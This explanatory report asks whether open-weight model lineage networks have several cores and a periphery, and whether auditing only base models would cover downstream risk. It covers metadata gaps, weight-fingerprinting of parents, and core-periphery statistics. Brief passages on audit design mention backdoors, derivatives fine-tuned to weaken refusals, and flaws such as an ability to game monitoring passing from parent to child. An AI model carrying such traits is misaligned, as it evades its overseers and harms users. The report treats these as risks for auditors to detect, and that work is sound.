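# Do open-weight models form several cores and a periphery, and would auditing only the cores cover most downstream risk?

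## What the question asks and why it matters

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People often publish modified versions, which others modify in turn, so the original ends up with descendants that its developer neither made nor checked. Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public repository of these models, keeps a partial record of which model came from which, and researchers have turned that record into a network. Anyone who has to test models on a limited budget will want to know whether this network consists of several dense cores and a sparse periphery, and whether testing only the core models would catch most of the risk in the rest.

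### One family of models

IBM's language model granite-3.1 has a family of ordinary size, with 147 members counted by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. These are IBM's original and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. Reusing an architecture or code does not count, and Longpre and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. A base model is one that other models derive from, and a root is one with no recorded parent. IBM's original is both. Some of its derivatives have derivatives of their own, which makes them base models but not roots.

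Developers make derivatives in four main ways, which Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) define briefly in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on new data, which changes its parameters. An adapter adds small trainable modules to the base model and leaves the original parameters frozen. Quantisation stores the parameters at lower numerical precision, so the model takes up less memory and runs faster. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models without further training.

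Of granite-3.1's eighteen children, five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantisations. The family contains no merges, so every derivative has one parent and the family diagram is a tree. A merge has more than one parent, so a family that includes one is not a tree. Wei and colleagues trace NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, for instance, to an image encoder from Google and a language model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

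The lineage graph combines all such families, with each model as a node and each recorded derivation as a link from the child to its parent. Wei and colleagues built theirs from the metadata of some 2.6 million models. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent but neither requires nor checks it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models there name no parent, so Granite-3.1 may well have more than 146 derivatives.

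A core is a group of nodes with many links to one another. The periphery consists of nodes with few or no links among themselves, like the thirteen quantised copies of granite-3.1, each of which links to IBM's original but not to the other twelve. A hub is a single node with very many links, and hubs need not form a core. If five popular base models each had ten thousand derivatives, and no links joined the five families, the network would have five hubs but no dense group. Some formal definitions allow a network only one core, while others allow several.

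In the granite tree, only two of the eighteen children, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. The 128 models from the grandchildren down therefore all got IBM's weights through one of those two, and one has far more offspring than the other. An audit of only IBM's original model would not examine either fine-tune.

### What an audit tests, and what counts as downstream risk

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They have whole companies in mind, and mainly companies that keep their weights to themselves. The audits at issue here are narrower. Their object is a single model, and they consist mostly of tests, which fall into five groups:

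- Dangerous capability: can the model give real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon?
- Safety behaviour: does it refuse harmful requests, and does it go on refusing when a user rephrases them?
- Hidden behaviour: does it contain a backdoor, a harmful response that stays dormant until a particular input sets it off?
- Bias: does it treat people differently according to the group they belong to?
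- Security: will it leak data, or obey instructions that an attacker has planted in its input?

Open weights complicate auditing because the model people run may differ from the one auditors tested. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that ordinary tests of the released version give only a lower bound on its worst behaviour. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) want evaluators to also fine-tune the model on harmful examples, prune it or edit it, and then test the result. Auditors of a base model can then learn something about derivatives that nobody has made yet, or at least about the kinds they thought to imitate.

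Downstream risk means harm weighted by use. The total is the sum of *u* × *h* over all the models that people run, where *u* is the amount of use a model gets and *h* is the expected harm per unit of use. A fine-tune with no users adds nothing to the total, but a model with few users can add a great deal. As an invented example, suppose that a quantised chat model has a million conversations a month, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of serious harm, and that a model retrained to assist with fraud has 500 conversations a month, each with a one-in-ten chance of harm. The expected number of harms each month is ten for the chat model and fifty for the fraud model. A ranking by downloads can therefore put models in the wrong order of risk.

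Use and harm per use are both hard to observe. A developer cannot see what people do with a model's weights on their own machines. Download counts are the usual substitute for use, but they are rough. Hugging Face (2026) warned in its spring report that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. Harm per use is even harder to observe because it depends on who the users are. Tse and colleagues observe that ordinary users do not need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a more capable team can do it once and publish the result.

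### The case for auditing only the bases

A core-only audit tests a short list of heavily used base models and none of their derivatives. The argument for it begins with the fact that there are too many models to audit one by one. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million, according to its *Hub documentation*. Casper and colleagues list evaluating even thousands of models as an open technical problem, because architectures differ, new models keep arriving, and every tampering test requires computation to alter the model first. Platforms already struggle to find and remove the models that break their own content rules.

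Auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues say that the supply of audit providers must grow fast without a loss of quality, and that audits giving more assurance cost more, so it matters where the effort goes. Even prominent base models have had little publicly reported testing of the kind that open weights call for. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for the most-downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading organisations and found tampering tests reported for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. The documentation for Granite-3.3, a later version of the IBM model above, has a section on keeping unsafe material out of the training data but does not mention tampering tests. Developers may run tests that they do not report, so the survey measures only disclosure. Still, an auditor could reasonably test one of the other nine families before any of their derivatives.

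Alibaba stated in August 2026 that its roughly 460 Qwen models had given rise to more than 300,000 derivatives, or about 650 per model, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. This is Alibaba's own count of its influence, and Hugging Face's figures from March were lower, at over 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Even the lowest figure comes to about 245 derivatives per Qwen model.

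Auditing a model that many others derive from is useful mainly if they inherit its flaws. There is reason to expect that they do, since a derivative starts from its parent's weights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) traces the worry about shared flaws to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed formally in 2021 that when many institutions rely on one algorithm, they all make the same mistakes and lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. Bommasani and colleagues extended the point in 2022 to the large general-purpose models on which other developers build. Tse and colleagues name biases, adversarial vulnerabilities and an ability to game monitoring among the flaws that could spread from parent to derivative and cause failures in many applications at once. But a single audit of the common ancestor may expose a flaw that thousands of models share, with less work than auditing each model.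 Brundage and colleagues call safety improvements to such upstream models "highly leveraged". They add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had audited that model as well.

Timing is another reason to audit the cores. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A bad audit result can therefore change what the public gets only if it comes before release. The Chinese developer Z.AI, for example, had vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and released the weights last. There is no comparable chance to audit derivatives, because thousands of new models may appear on Hugging Face in a day and most of their makers have no arrangement with any auditor.

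Tse and colleagues note that repairing a base model after release helps only the downstream developers who choose to adopt the repair. Because the benefit of an audit depends on who acts on it, a core-only audit should be judged by its coverage, which is the share of total downstream risk it would detect. Coverage does not measure how much of that risk anyone then removes.

### Three questions inside one

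The argument for a core-only audit mixes claims about a network with claims about the models in it, and evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another. It helps to ask about shape, concentration and inheritance separately:

1. Shape: does the lineage graph have several dense cores and a sparse periphery?
2. Concentration: do a few base models account for most of the descent and most of the use?
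3. Inheritance: do derivatives carry their parents' risks, and do they carry others that their parents lacked?

Each needs a different kind of evidence. Determining the shape of the graph requires comparing it with random networks that have equally large hubs, since hubs alone can look like cores. Measuring concentration requires counting descendants and users separately, because a base model can have thousands of derivatives that hardly anyone runs. Establishing inheritance requires experiments that test a parent and its child for the same hazard and compare the results. The answer may well differ between hazards, and between a quantised copy and a fine-tune on new data.

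A network can be concentrated without having any cores, as with the five unconnected hubs described earlier. Those hubs would suit an auditor well, since the list of models to test would be obvious. A circle of hobbyists who kept merging one another's models, by contrast, would create a very dense core, but auditing it would waste money if few other people used the results. The "core" in "core-only audit" loosely refers to heavily used base models, which may or may not be cores in the network sense.

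The network's shape still matters to an auditor, mainly because of merges. A model merged from different families has a parent in each, and a clean result for one parent is no evidence about the other. Someone who audited only the Qwen parent of Eagle2.5-8B would have learned nothing about the part that came from Google.

Even when every model in a family descends from one original, an audit of that original can miss flaws in its derivatives. In the granite family, all 146 recorded derivatives descend from IBM's original. If the original had picked up a bias from its training data and no later training removed it, one audit would find a flaw present in all 147 models. But two of the fine-tunes have derivatives of their own. If the one with more derivatives had weakened the model's refusals, the weakness would have passed to every model below it, and an audit of the original would have missed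 it. Auditors could have caught the problem by testing that fine-tune too, but testing the original would not have shown them that they needed to.

Even if every flaw passed from parent to child, auditing a short list of models would miss most of the roots if the models in use descended from many thousands of them.

Even if the answers to all three questions were favourable, auditing the cores would miss some harm. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) argue that auditors mostly test either the underlying model alone or the finished application from the outside, and overlook what happens in between. They describe a workplace support chatbot that receives a message from an employee who feels overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate classification service labels the case a crisis,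 and an open-weight model writes a reply to match. The employee's passing stress ends in a formal report. The open-weight model followed its instructions, so an auditor who tested it, or any of its ancestors, might find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues, who argue strongly for upstream audits, also want checks on particular high-risk deployments.

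## Building the lineage graph from public records

Testing for cores and counting descendants both require a list of models and a list of the links between them. On Hugging Face, the links come from `base_model`, an optional field for a model's parent in the structured metadata at the top of its model card, a text file that describes the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader should enter one identifier for a fine-tune, an adapter or a quantised copy, and a list of identifiers for a merge. Hugging Face's software infers the type of link unless the uploader sets it, then publishes the result as tags that anyone can download.

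### From metadata to links

Wei and colleagues built their network in five steps:

1. They downloaded the metadata of every public model on 3 February 2026. Of the 28 fields in each record, they needed mainly the identifier, the creation time, the tags and the fields taken from the model card.
2. They read the parent from any tag beginning with `base_model:`.
3. For models without such a tag, they searched three other fields in order. One comes from an adapter's configuration file, and the other two come from the model card.
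4. They labelled each link as a fine-tune, adapter, quantisation or merge, or as unspecified if they could identify the parent but not the method.
5. They removed empty entries, links from a model to itself, and unspecified links.

Step 3 applies only to models that have no parent tag. If a model's tag names one parent and its adapter file names another, the procedure keeps the tag and nobody notices the conflict. An auditor could instead read every field for every model and list the conflicts, which are easy-to-find signs of a mistake. The adapter file is especially useful because an adapter does not run without its base model, so the uploader has a practical reason to get the entry right. However, the entry may hold only the path to a folder on the uploader's own computer.

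The cleaning in step 5 reduced the network from about 750,000 models with a valid relationship to about 685,000, a loss of nearly 9%. Dropping unspecified links makes sense in a study that compares types of link, but an audit should keep them because they identify the parent model and omit only how the new model was derived from it.

Laufer and colleagues had collected their 1.86 million models in much the same way. Hugging Face's interface returns at most 1,000 models per list, so they paged through the lists for the metadata and then requested each model card separately. The full dataset is about 10 gigabytes but only half a gigabyte without the cards, so anyone with a laptop can map the declared links.

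### Choices that change the graph

The two groups differ more in how they used the links than in how they obtained them. Wei and colleagues kept all four types in one network. Laufer and colleagues excluded merges, adapters and quantised copies when they compared the traits of related models. When they measured the depth of families, they kept only the first-listed parent of each merge. This turns every family into a tree, which suited their purpose, but it would make the network unsuitable for finding cores because it deletes most of the links between families.

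The merge label also covers different operations. Wei and colleagues' network counts NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B as a merge, with one parent from Google and one from Alibaba. Averaging an image encoder's weights with a language model's is impossible, so NVIDIA must have joined the two as working parts. A flaw in one part might then remain intact, whereas averaging might dilute it. Checking whether the parents share an architecture would separate the two cases.

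Quantised copies and adapters make up more than half of the network. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, examined over 400,000 declared relationships and found that 99.41% of quantised models have no children. Removing quantised models would therefore shrink the periphery but leave almost every path between base models in place. The number of quantised nodes also depends on how uploaders package them. Hugging Face advises uploaders to put quantised versions in a separate repository. Eight versions add one node to the graph if they share a repository, or eight if each has its own. Analysts should run any test for cores both with and without quantised copies. They need to keep the copies when measuring use, because Bin Adil and Aamir say that GGUF, a file format common for quantised models, accounts for a large fraction of downloads.

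Developers often release a model in several sizes. Laufer and colleagues treat Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B as roots of separate families because each is listed as its own base model. This is right as long as the developer trained each size separately. However, *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) found some similarity between sizes. It compared more than 110 pairs of models by correlating the overall magnitude of their weights layer by layer. Pairs with a common base tended to score highest, followed by pairs of different sizes from one series, then independently trained pairs. Different sizes of a model share a training pipeline, so they could share a flaw from it. An auditor who treats each size as a root gets a longer list of models to test and may find the same flaw several times.

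Successive versions raise a similar problem. Hugging Face's `new_version` field points users to a model's successor but does not count as parentage. Wei and colleagues note that the metadata may not link Qwen2 to Qwen3, even though Qwen3 clearly continues Qwen2. This continuity does not show whether Alibaba reused any weights. It seems safest to leave sizes and versions unlinked unless there is evidence of reuse, and to record each model's series in a separate column. The auditor can then count roots by model or by series.

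### Missing and mistaken parents

Undeclared links are a bigger problem. The claim that more than 60% of models have no documented parent goes back to Horwitz and colleagues, who mapped the repository in what they call the Model Atlas. They write that over 60% of the atlas is unknown, mainly because uploaders often leave out the parent, but also that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent, which leaves over 70% that do not. Wei and colleagues' data fit the higher figure, since only about 29% of the models they collected had a valid relationship.

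Some models that list no parent were trained from scratch, but their empty field looks the same as one that an uploader forgot to fill in. The gaps are probably not random. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, which suggests that records get worse further from the root.

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports a survey in which both people who publish models and people who reuse them picked scattered registries and undocumented base models as the worst barriers to tracing lineage. Even when a model's parent is known, the method used to adapt it may not be. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty.

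Sometimes the missing parent is in the text of the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a simple way to find it on 2,055 derivatives, nearly all of them fine-tunes. The method removes the card's metadata block, extracts every model identifier from the remaining text and guesses that the first one is the parent. It was right 54% of the time, compared with 44% for a standard method that predicts links from the rest of the graph. The rate is likely to be lower for cards with an empty parent field, where the method matters most, because their uploaders probably write less in the text too.

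Some parent models also disappear from the site. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 no longer existed there. One was the original copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and its removal left 3,038 broken references. The researchers restored its node by hand. A cleaning script that dropped links to nonexistent models would have removed all 3,038 links.

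Records change after release, even for official models. In *add base model metadata*, Hugging Face employee davanstrien proposed adding the missing parent entry for one of IBM's Granite models, and a maintainer accepted the change. In any earlier snapshot, that model would look like a root.

Some mistakes come from the design of the `base_model` field, which Hugging Face uses for fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies alike. A participant in the Hugging Face discussion *Add base_model* pointed out that this is awkward when someone quantises a merge and copies its metadata, because the copied field already lists the models that went into the merge. If the uploader forgets to replace that list with the merge's name, the quantised copy appears in the graph as a sibling of the merge instead of its child.

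Finally, some developers lie about where a model came from. Bin Adil and Aamir report that in June 2024 the Llama3-V project was found to be substantially copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Such copying can be detected from the weights but not from the metadata.

### Recovering parents from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so a derivative stays numerically close to its parent. modelDNA, a tool built by Bin Adil and Aamir, relies on this closeness and doesn't need to download whole models. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive numbers from each weight matrix. The blocks' positions depend on the matrix's layer, role and size but not on its contents, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in exactly the same places. For a model with seven billion parameters, it takes around two minutes to read the 100 to 300 megabytes needed,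 compared with about 15 gigabytes for the whole model.

The tool then compares four properties of the two models:

- how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer;
- the small vectors that rescale or shift values inside the network;
- the cosine similarity of the sampled weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated;
- the largest singular values of the matrices, which stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the weights.

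The cosine alone is often decisive. A copy of Mistral-7B quantised to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A statistical model combines the four comparisons into a probability. The tool reports a parent if the probability is at least 0.90, and only suggestive evidence if it is between 0.50 and 0.90. If the tool cannot compute one of the comparisons, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so a missing comparison never counts as a match.

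Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on real models whose parents they had confirmed from the developers' documentation. It picked the right parent for all 13 derivatives and produced no false match in 107 wrong pairings. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66. But with only 107 wrong pairings tested, the true rate of false matches could still be nearly 3%. At that rate, a model compared with all 37 bases in the tool's database would get about one false parent on average. The wide gap between the scores makes a rate that high unlikely, but the test is too small to justify trusting a graph of millions of models built with the tool yet.

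Horwitz and colleagues tried the harder task of rebuilding whole families. They measured the distance between the weights of every two models and added rules based on patterns in the declared links. Two of these rules are that parents appear on the site before their children, which holds for 99.73% of declared pairs, and that quantised copies have no children. After thinning each family to a manageable size, they recovered 79% of the parents in a Qwen family, 80% in a Llama family and 85% in a Stable Diffusion family. Without the rule about quantised copies, the Llama result fell to 37%, because a quantised copy is so close to its original that the algorithm often picks the wrong one as the parent. Some of the remaining links counted as wrong may reflect mistakes in the metadata used as the answer key.

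#### Why modelDNA guards against false accusations

In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error in identifying a model's parents, and they set their tool's thresholds to miss some true parents rather than name a wrong one.

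An auditor who calculates coverage should use a higher threshold for accepting links, because a false link counts a model as covered when it never came from the audited base. A lower threshold is better when an auditor has found a backdoor in a base model and wants to trace everything that might contain it, since missing a real descendant could do much more harm than testing an unrelated model.

#### Merges

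Most merging methods compute each weight of the new model as a weighted sum of the parents' corresponding weights, exactly or nearly so. The same sum must then hold for the samples. If *y* is the sample from the merge and *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the samples from its parents, then

*y* ≈ α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂ + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1

and the α's are the proportions of the merge. Solving for them directly fails, because the parents are usually fine-tunes of one base and their weights are almost identical. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore subtract the base from every sample, which leaves only the changes that each fine-tune made. Changes from separate training runs tend to point in unrelated directions, so ordinary least squares can tell them apart.

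Monarch-7B merges three parent models. Its maker published the proportions as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated them as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool still classed the case as ambiguous. Two of the parents had changed the base model in almost the same way, and the merging method had added random noise.

The calculation also needs a list of candidate parents, and a bad list gives misleading proportions. Bin Adil and Aamir ran it on AlphaMonarch-7B, a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, with the true parent left off the list. The calculation assigned 0.44 of the model to a grandparent. The tool did not classify the model as a merge, but someone who looked only at the proportions might have.

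#### Which model came first

Similarity between two models does not show which is the parent. Upload dates usually identify the parent, but Hugging Face began recording them only on 2 March 2022 and gave every older model that date. A re-upload also has a later date than the model it copies.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, use a third member of the family to identify which of two models is the parent. Consider a parent with two children, fine-tuned independently. Measured from the parent, the changes that lead to the two children are unrelated, so the cosine between them is near 0. Measured from one child, the changes that lead to the parent and to the other child partly coincide, because both include undoing that child's own fine-tuning. If the two fine-tuning changes are unrelated and equally large, this cosine is about 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is taken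 to be the parent. On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child comparisons. It requires a third relative and can fail when the two children changed in similar ways. The test labels came from declared metadata, so they may contain some of the errors described above.

### Reconstructing a tree without the weights

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) infers lineage using only the probabilities that models assign to text. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants keep some of that gain. If model B was made by training model A on one task, B should assign higher probabilities than A to that task's examples and about the same probabilities to everything else. If B assigns higher probabilities on two tasks, another generation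 probably lies between A and B. If A assigns higher probabilities on some task, A is probably not B's ancestor. The method scores every possible parent-child pair this way and finds the tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each, which they had trained themselves. It found the right parent for 74% of the models when they used the actual training examples, and for 56% when they used new examples of the same kind. Naming the root as every model's parent scored 32%.

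The probability method assumes that the set includes every model in the tree, and it must give each model except the root a parent from that set. If a developer deleted a fine-tune or kept it private, the method would attach that model's children to the wrong parent, and nothing in the result would mark the error. The assumption is not safe on Hugging Face, where 1,612 source models were missing in 2025. The method also needs a known list of tasks and does not handle merges, and its main test assumed a known root. There is little reason to do without the weights when they are public. On the same test trees, plain distances between weights recovered every link, though not its direction. The probability method is more useful for models that a company offers only through an online service.

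### What weight comparison misses

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, called the teacher. The new model may behave much like the teacher, but it uses none of the teacher's weights, so it is not a derivative and comparing weights cannot connect the two. Anyone tracing a flaw in the teacher's behaviour may still want to know about the connection, and will have to find it in documentation or by comparing the two models' outputs.

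Weight comparison can also miss models that reuse weights. SOLAR-10.7B's developers built it by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and modelDNA found no match because it cannot yet align networks of different depths. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder or rotate its weights, which defeats three of the tool's four comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that the tool would catch someone who retrains the model to avoid detection.

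### Errors to look for

Most of these errors leave a recognisable sign in the data, and an analyst can search for them before testing the graph for cores.

| Error | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared parent | No parent entry, but the same architecture as a popular base | Search the card for model names, then compare weights |
| Deleted parent | Several models name an identifier that no longer exists | Restore the missing node before cleaning the links |
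| Parent list copied from a merge | A quantised copy has two or more parents | Look for a merge with the same parents |
| Skipped generation | The weights are closer to another derivative than to the declared parent | Check the dates, since siblings from similar training runs can also be this close |
| Duplicate upload | Two nodes have identical weights | Combine them, but add up their downloads |
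| Wrong link type | The label says "quantised" but the weights are at full precision, or the reverse | Go by the number format of the weights |
| Reversed link | The child is older than its parent, or the links form a loop | Compare weights with a third relative, especially if a date is 2 March 2022 |
| Undeclared merge | One declared parent, but adding a second candidate explains much of the remaining difference in weights | Estimate the proportions |
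| False claim of descent | The model is no closer to its declared parent than unrelated models are | Rule out added layers and reordered weights before saying so publicly |
| Distillation | No similarity in the weights, but the card or training data names a teacher | Record it as a separate type of link |
| Later correction | The parent appears in one snapshot and not in an earlier one | Date each snapshot and rerun the analysis on a newer one |

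## Choosing a definition of core and periphery, and a test

Even a perfectly recorded lineage graph can have cores under one definition and none under another. Ansari and Pawanesh (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Core-Periphery and Community Detection Paradigms* that network science has no universally accepted definition of core-periphery structure or standard way to detect it. Methods differ in how many cores they allow, whether they assign each peripheral node to a particular core, and which random networks they use for comparison. A claim that a network has cores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which choices the analyst made.

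### One core and one periphery

Borgatti and Everett (1999), in *Models of core/periphery structures*, gave the idea its first formal definition. In their ideal network, every core node links to every other node, and no two peripheral nodes link to each other. To compare a real network with the ideal, let *a*ᵢⱼ be 1 if nodes *i* and *j* share a link and 0 if they do not. Let *b*ᵢⱼ be 1 if at least one of the two is in the core and 0 if both are peripheral. The overlap between the two networks, added up over all pairs of nodes, is

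ρ = Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*b*ᵢⱼ

Labelling every node as core would maximise this sum, so Borgatti and Everett measure fit by the correlation between the *a* and *b* values, which equals 1 only if the network matches the ideal exactly. The simplest perfect match is a star, in which one central node links to all the others and no others link to each other. A base model whose only derivatives are quantised copies forms a star.

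Few real networks come close to the ideal, because it requires every peripheral node to link to every core node. Borgatti and Everett recommend a looser version that ignores pairs between core and peripheral nodes, so the fit depends only on a dense core and a sparse periphery. In a network of citations between social work journals, the best correlation was 0.54 with the strict version and 0.86 with the looser one. The looser version also makes more sense for lineage, since a derivative with one parent cannot link to every model in a core.

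How to test the fit depends on how the core nodes were chosen. Borgatti and Everett tested a guess that the males in a troop of monkeys formed the core of its social network. The correlation was 0.206, which was not significant because randomly reshuffling the monkeys gave values that high too often. This test was fair because the guess did not come from the data. If a program instead searches for the core with the highest correlation, the same test will always give a significant result, because the program has already picked the best of all possible lists. An auditor could use the reshuffling test on ten base models named in advance, but if an algorithm chooses the core, the auditor also has to run the algorithm on random networks and compare the results.

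A division into two groups may also be too coarse. *Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Rombach, Porter and colleagues, 2013) instead gives every node a score between 0 and 1. Its method tries 10,000 combinations of core size and boundary sharpness, finds the best arrangement of nodes for each, and gives more weight to the combinations that fit well. An auditor could work down the resulting ranking until the budget ran out.

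### What chance alone would produce

The choice of random network matters more than the choice of score. The simplest kind, the Erdős–Rényi network, has the same number of nodes and links as the real one but with the links placed at random, so all its nodes have roughly similar numbers of links. Any network with hubs will look unusual beside it, so the comparison may only confirm that hubs exist.

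The configuration model keeps every node's degree, which is its number of links. One can picture it as cutting every link in half and rejoining the halves at random. A node with ten thousand links still has ten thousand, but they lead to random places. If the network has *M* links, it has 2*M* halves, and the expected number of links between nodes *i* and *j* is

*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ / 2*M*

where *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are their degrees. Two hubs should therefore share a link quite often by chance, and two nodes with one link each almost never.

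Kojaku and Masuda (2017), in *Core-periphery structure requires something else in the network*, proved that a network divided into one core and one periphery can never show the expected pattern more strongly than this model predicts. Their example is a network that researchers often use to test new methods. It consists of the 34 members of an American university karate club in the early 1970s and 78 links, each joining two members who socialised outside the club. During the study, a dispute between the club's president and its instructor split the members into two camps.

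Borgatti and Everett's method puts both men in a single core. The core members have 64 link-halves and everyone else has 92, for a total of 156, twice the number of links (78). The configuration model predicts that 64 × 64 / 156, or about 26.3, of these halves lead from one core member to another. The other expected values follow the same way.

| Where the links run | Observed | Expected | Difference |
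|---|---|---|---|
| Within the core | 10 | 26.25 | −16.25 |
| Within the periphery | 38 | 54.25 | −16.25 |
| Between core and periphery | 54 | 37.74 | +16.26 |

The within-group rows count each link twice, once from each end, so the core has 5 internal links and the periphery has 19. Adding the 54 links between the core and the periphery gives 78 links in total.

The core looks dense because its members have so many links, but they have fewer links with one another than people with that many links would have if they chose at random. The periphery also has fewer internal links than expected by chance, and there are more links between the two groups. Network scientists call this pattern bipartite-like, after bipartite networks, such as those of buyers and sellers, in which all links run from one group to the other.

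The equal differences in the table are no accident. Call the core group 1 and the periphery group 2. Let *L* stand for the observed counts and *E* for the expected ones. The configuration model keeps every node's degree, so it also keeps each group's total:

*L*₁₁ + *L*₁₂ = *E*₁₁ + *E*₁₂

*L*₂₂ + *L*₁₂ = *E*₂₂ + *E*₁₂

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the links between the groups and leaves

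*L*₁₁ − *E*₁₁ = *L*₂₂ − *E*₂₂

If the core has more internal links than expected, the periphery must have exactly as many extra, so a core with more than expected and a periphery with fewer is impossible. With two groups, the only possible departures from chance are two communities, each with extra internal links, or the bipartite-like pattern of the karate club. Arthur (2024), in *Constraints on Meso-Scale Structure in Complex Networks*, gave a shorter derivation and extended the result to networks whose links have a direction.

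The proof shows that node degrees already account for a single core, not that the core is an illusion. An analyst who reports a single core has therefore mostly reported which nodes are hubs, which may be all that an auditor looking for popular base models needs. Kojaku and Masuda limit the result to hard divisions into two groups, which excludes continuous scores like those of Rombach and colleagues.

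Other measures can still be used to test a single core. *Statistical inference for core-periphery structures* (2025) requires links to be densest within the core, sparser between core and periphery, and sparsest within the periphery. It tests that ordering against Erdős–Rényi networks and networks that allow for differences in degree. In thirteen real networks, significant core-periphery structure was less common than the usual view that it is almost universal suggests.

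### Why a third group makes the pattern possible

With three groups, the core can have a surplus of links both within itself and with its periphery, as long as it has a shortage of links with the third group. Kojaku and Masuda listed every combination of surpluses and shortages that the arithmetic allows, and found eight for three groups and 49 for four.

One of the eight has two cores that share a periphery. In this invented example, each number is the difference from the configuration model, and every row adds up to zero, as it must:

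| | Core A | Core B | Shared periphery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core A | +10 | −20 | +10 |
| Core B | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Shared periphery | +10 | +10 | −20 |

Both cores are denser than chance and the periphery is sparser, but only because the two cores have few links with each other. If they had many, the analyst would again find one large core, as in the two-group result.

A third group is necessary but may not be enough, because it also has to be big. Arthur worked out how big for a core and periphery that have no links to the rest of the network. The core is denser than chance only if

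*S*(core) × *S*(rest) > *S*(between)²

where *S*(core) and *S*(rest) are twice the number of links inside the core and in the rest of the network, and *S*(between) is the number of links between the core and its periphery. Suppose that the core is two hubs that link to each other, each with a thousand peripheral nodes. Then *S*(core) is 2 and *S*(between) is 2,000, so *S*(rest) must be more than two million, which means over a million links elsewhere. The same two hubs could fail the test in one snapshot of a growing network and pass it in a later one, though nothing about them had changed. Anyone comparing snapshots should check whether a "new" core has gained any links.

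Arthur also shows that a fitted statistical model can find a core-periphery pattern that the configuration model rejects. Such a model estimates which groups and link probabilities could have produced the network. Arthur built a small network from a core, a periphery and a separate community, and the fitted model recovered all three. Comparison with the configuration model instead classified the core and periphery as bipartite-like. The core-periphery pattern was real, but it was unsurprising because it also appeared often in a thousand random networks with the same degrees. A fitted model can therefore describe how a network is put together, but showing that its cores are more than an effect of hubs requires comparison with the configuration model.

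### Several cores, each with its own periphery

Kojaku and Masuda had already proposed a way to find several cores in *Finding multiple core-periphery pairs in networks* (2017), where they compared networks with Erdős–Rényi ones. The later paper uses the configuration model instead. Both divide the network into core-periphery pairs, each made up of one core and the periphery attached to it. The later version looks for the division with the highest value of

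*Q* = (1/2*M*) Σ (*a*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*M*)(*x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ) δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ)

The sum runs over all nodes *i* and *j*, and each part has a simple meaning:

- *a*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*M* is the actual number of links between two nodes, 0 or 1, minus the number that the configuration model predicts.
- *x* is 1 for a core node and 0 for a peripheral one, so *x*ᵢ + *x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is 1 if at least one of the two nodes is in a core, and 0 if both are peripheral.
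- *c* is the number of the core-periphery pair that a node belongs to, and δ(*c*ᵢ, *c*ⱼ) is 1 if both nodes belong to the same one and 0 otherwise.
- 1/2*M* keeps the result between −1 and 1.

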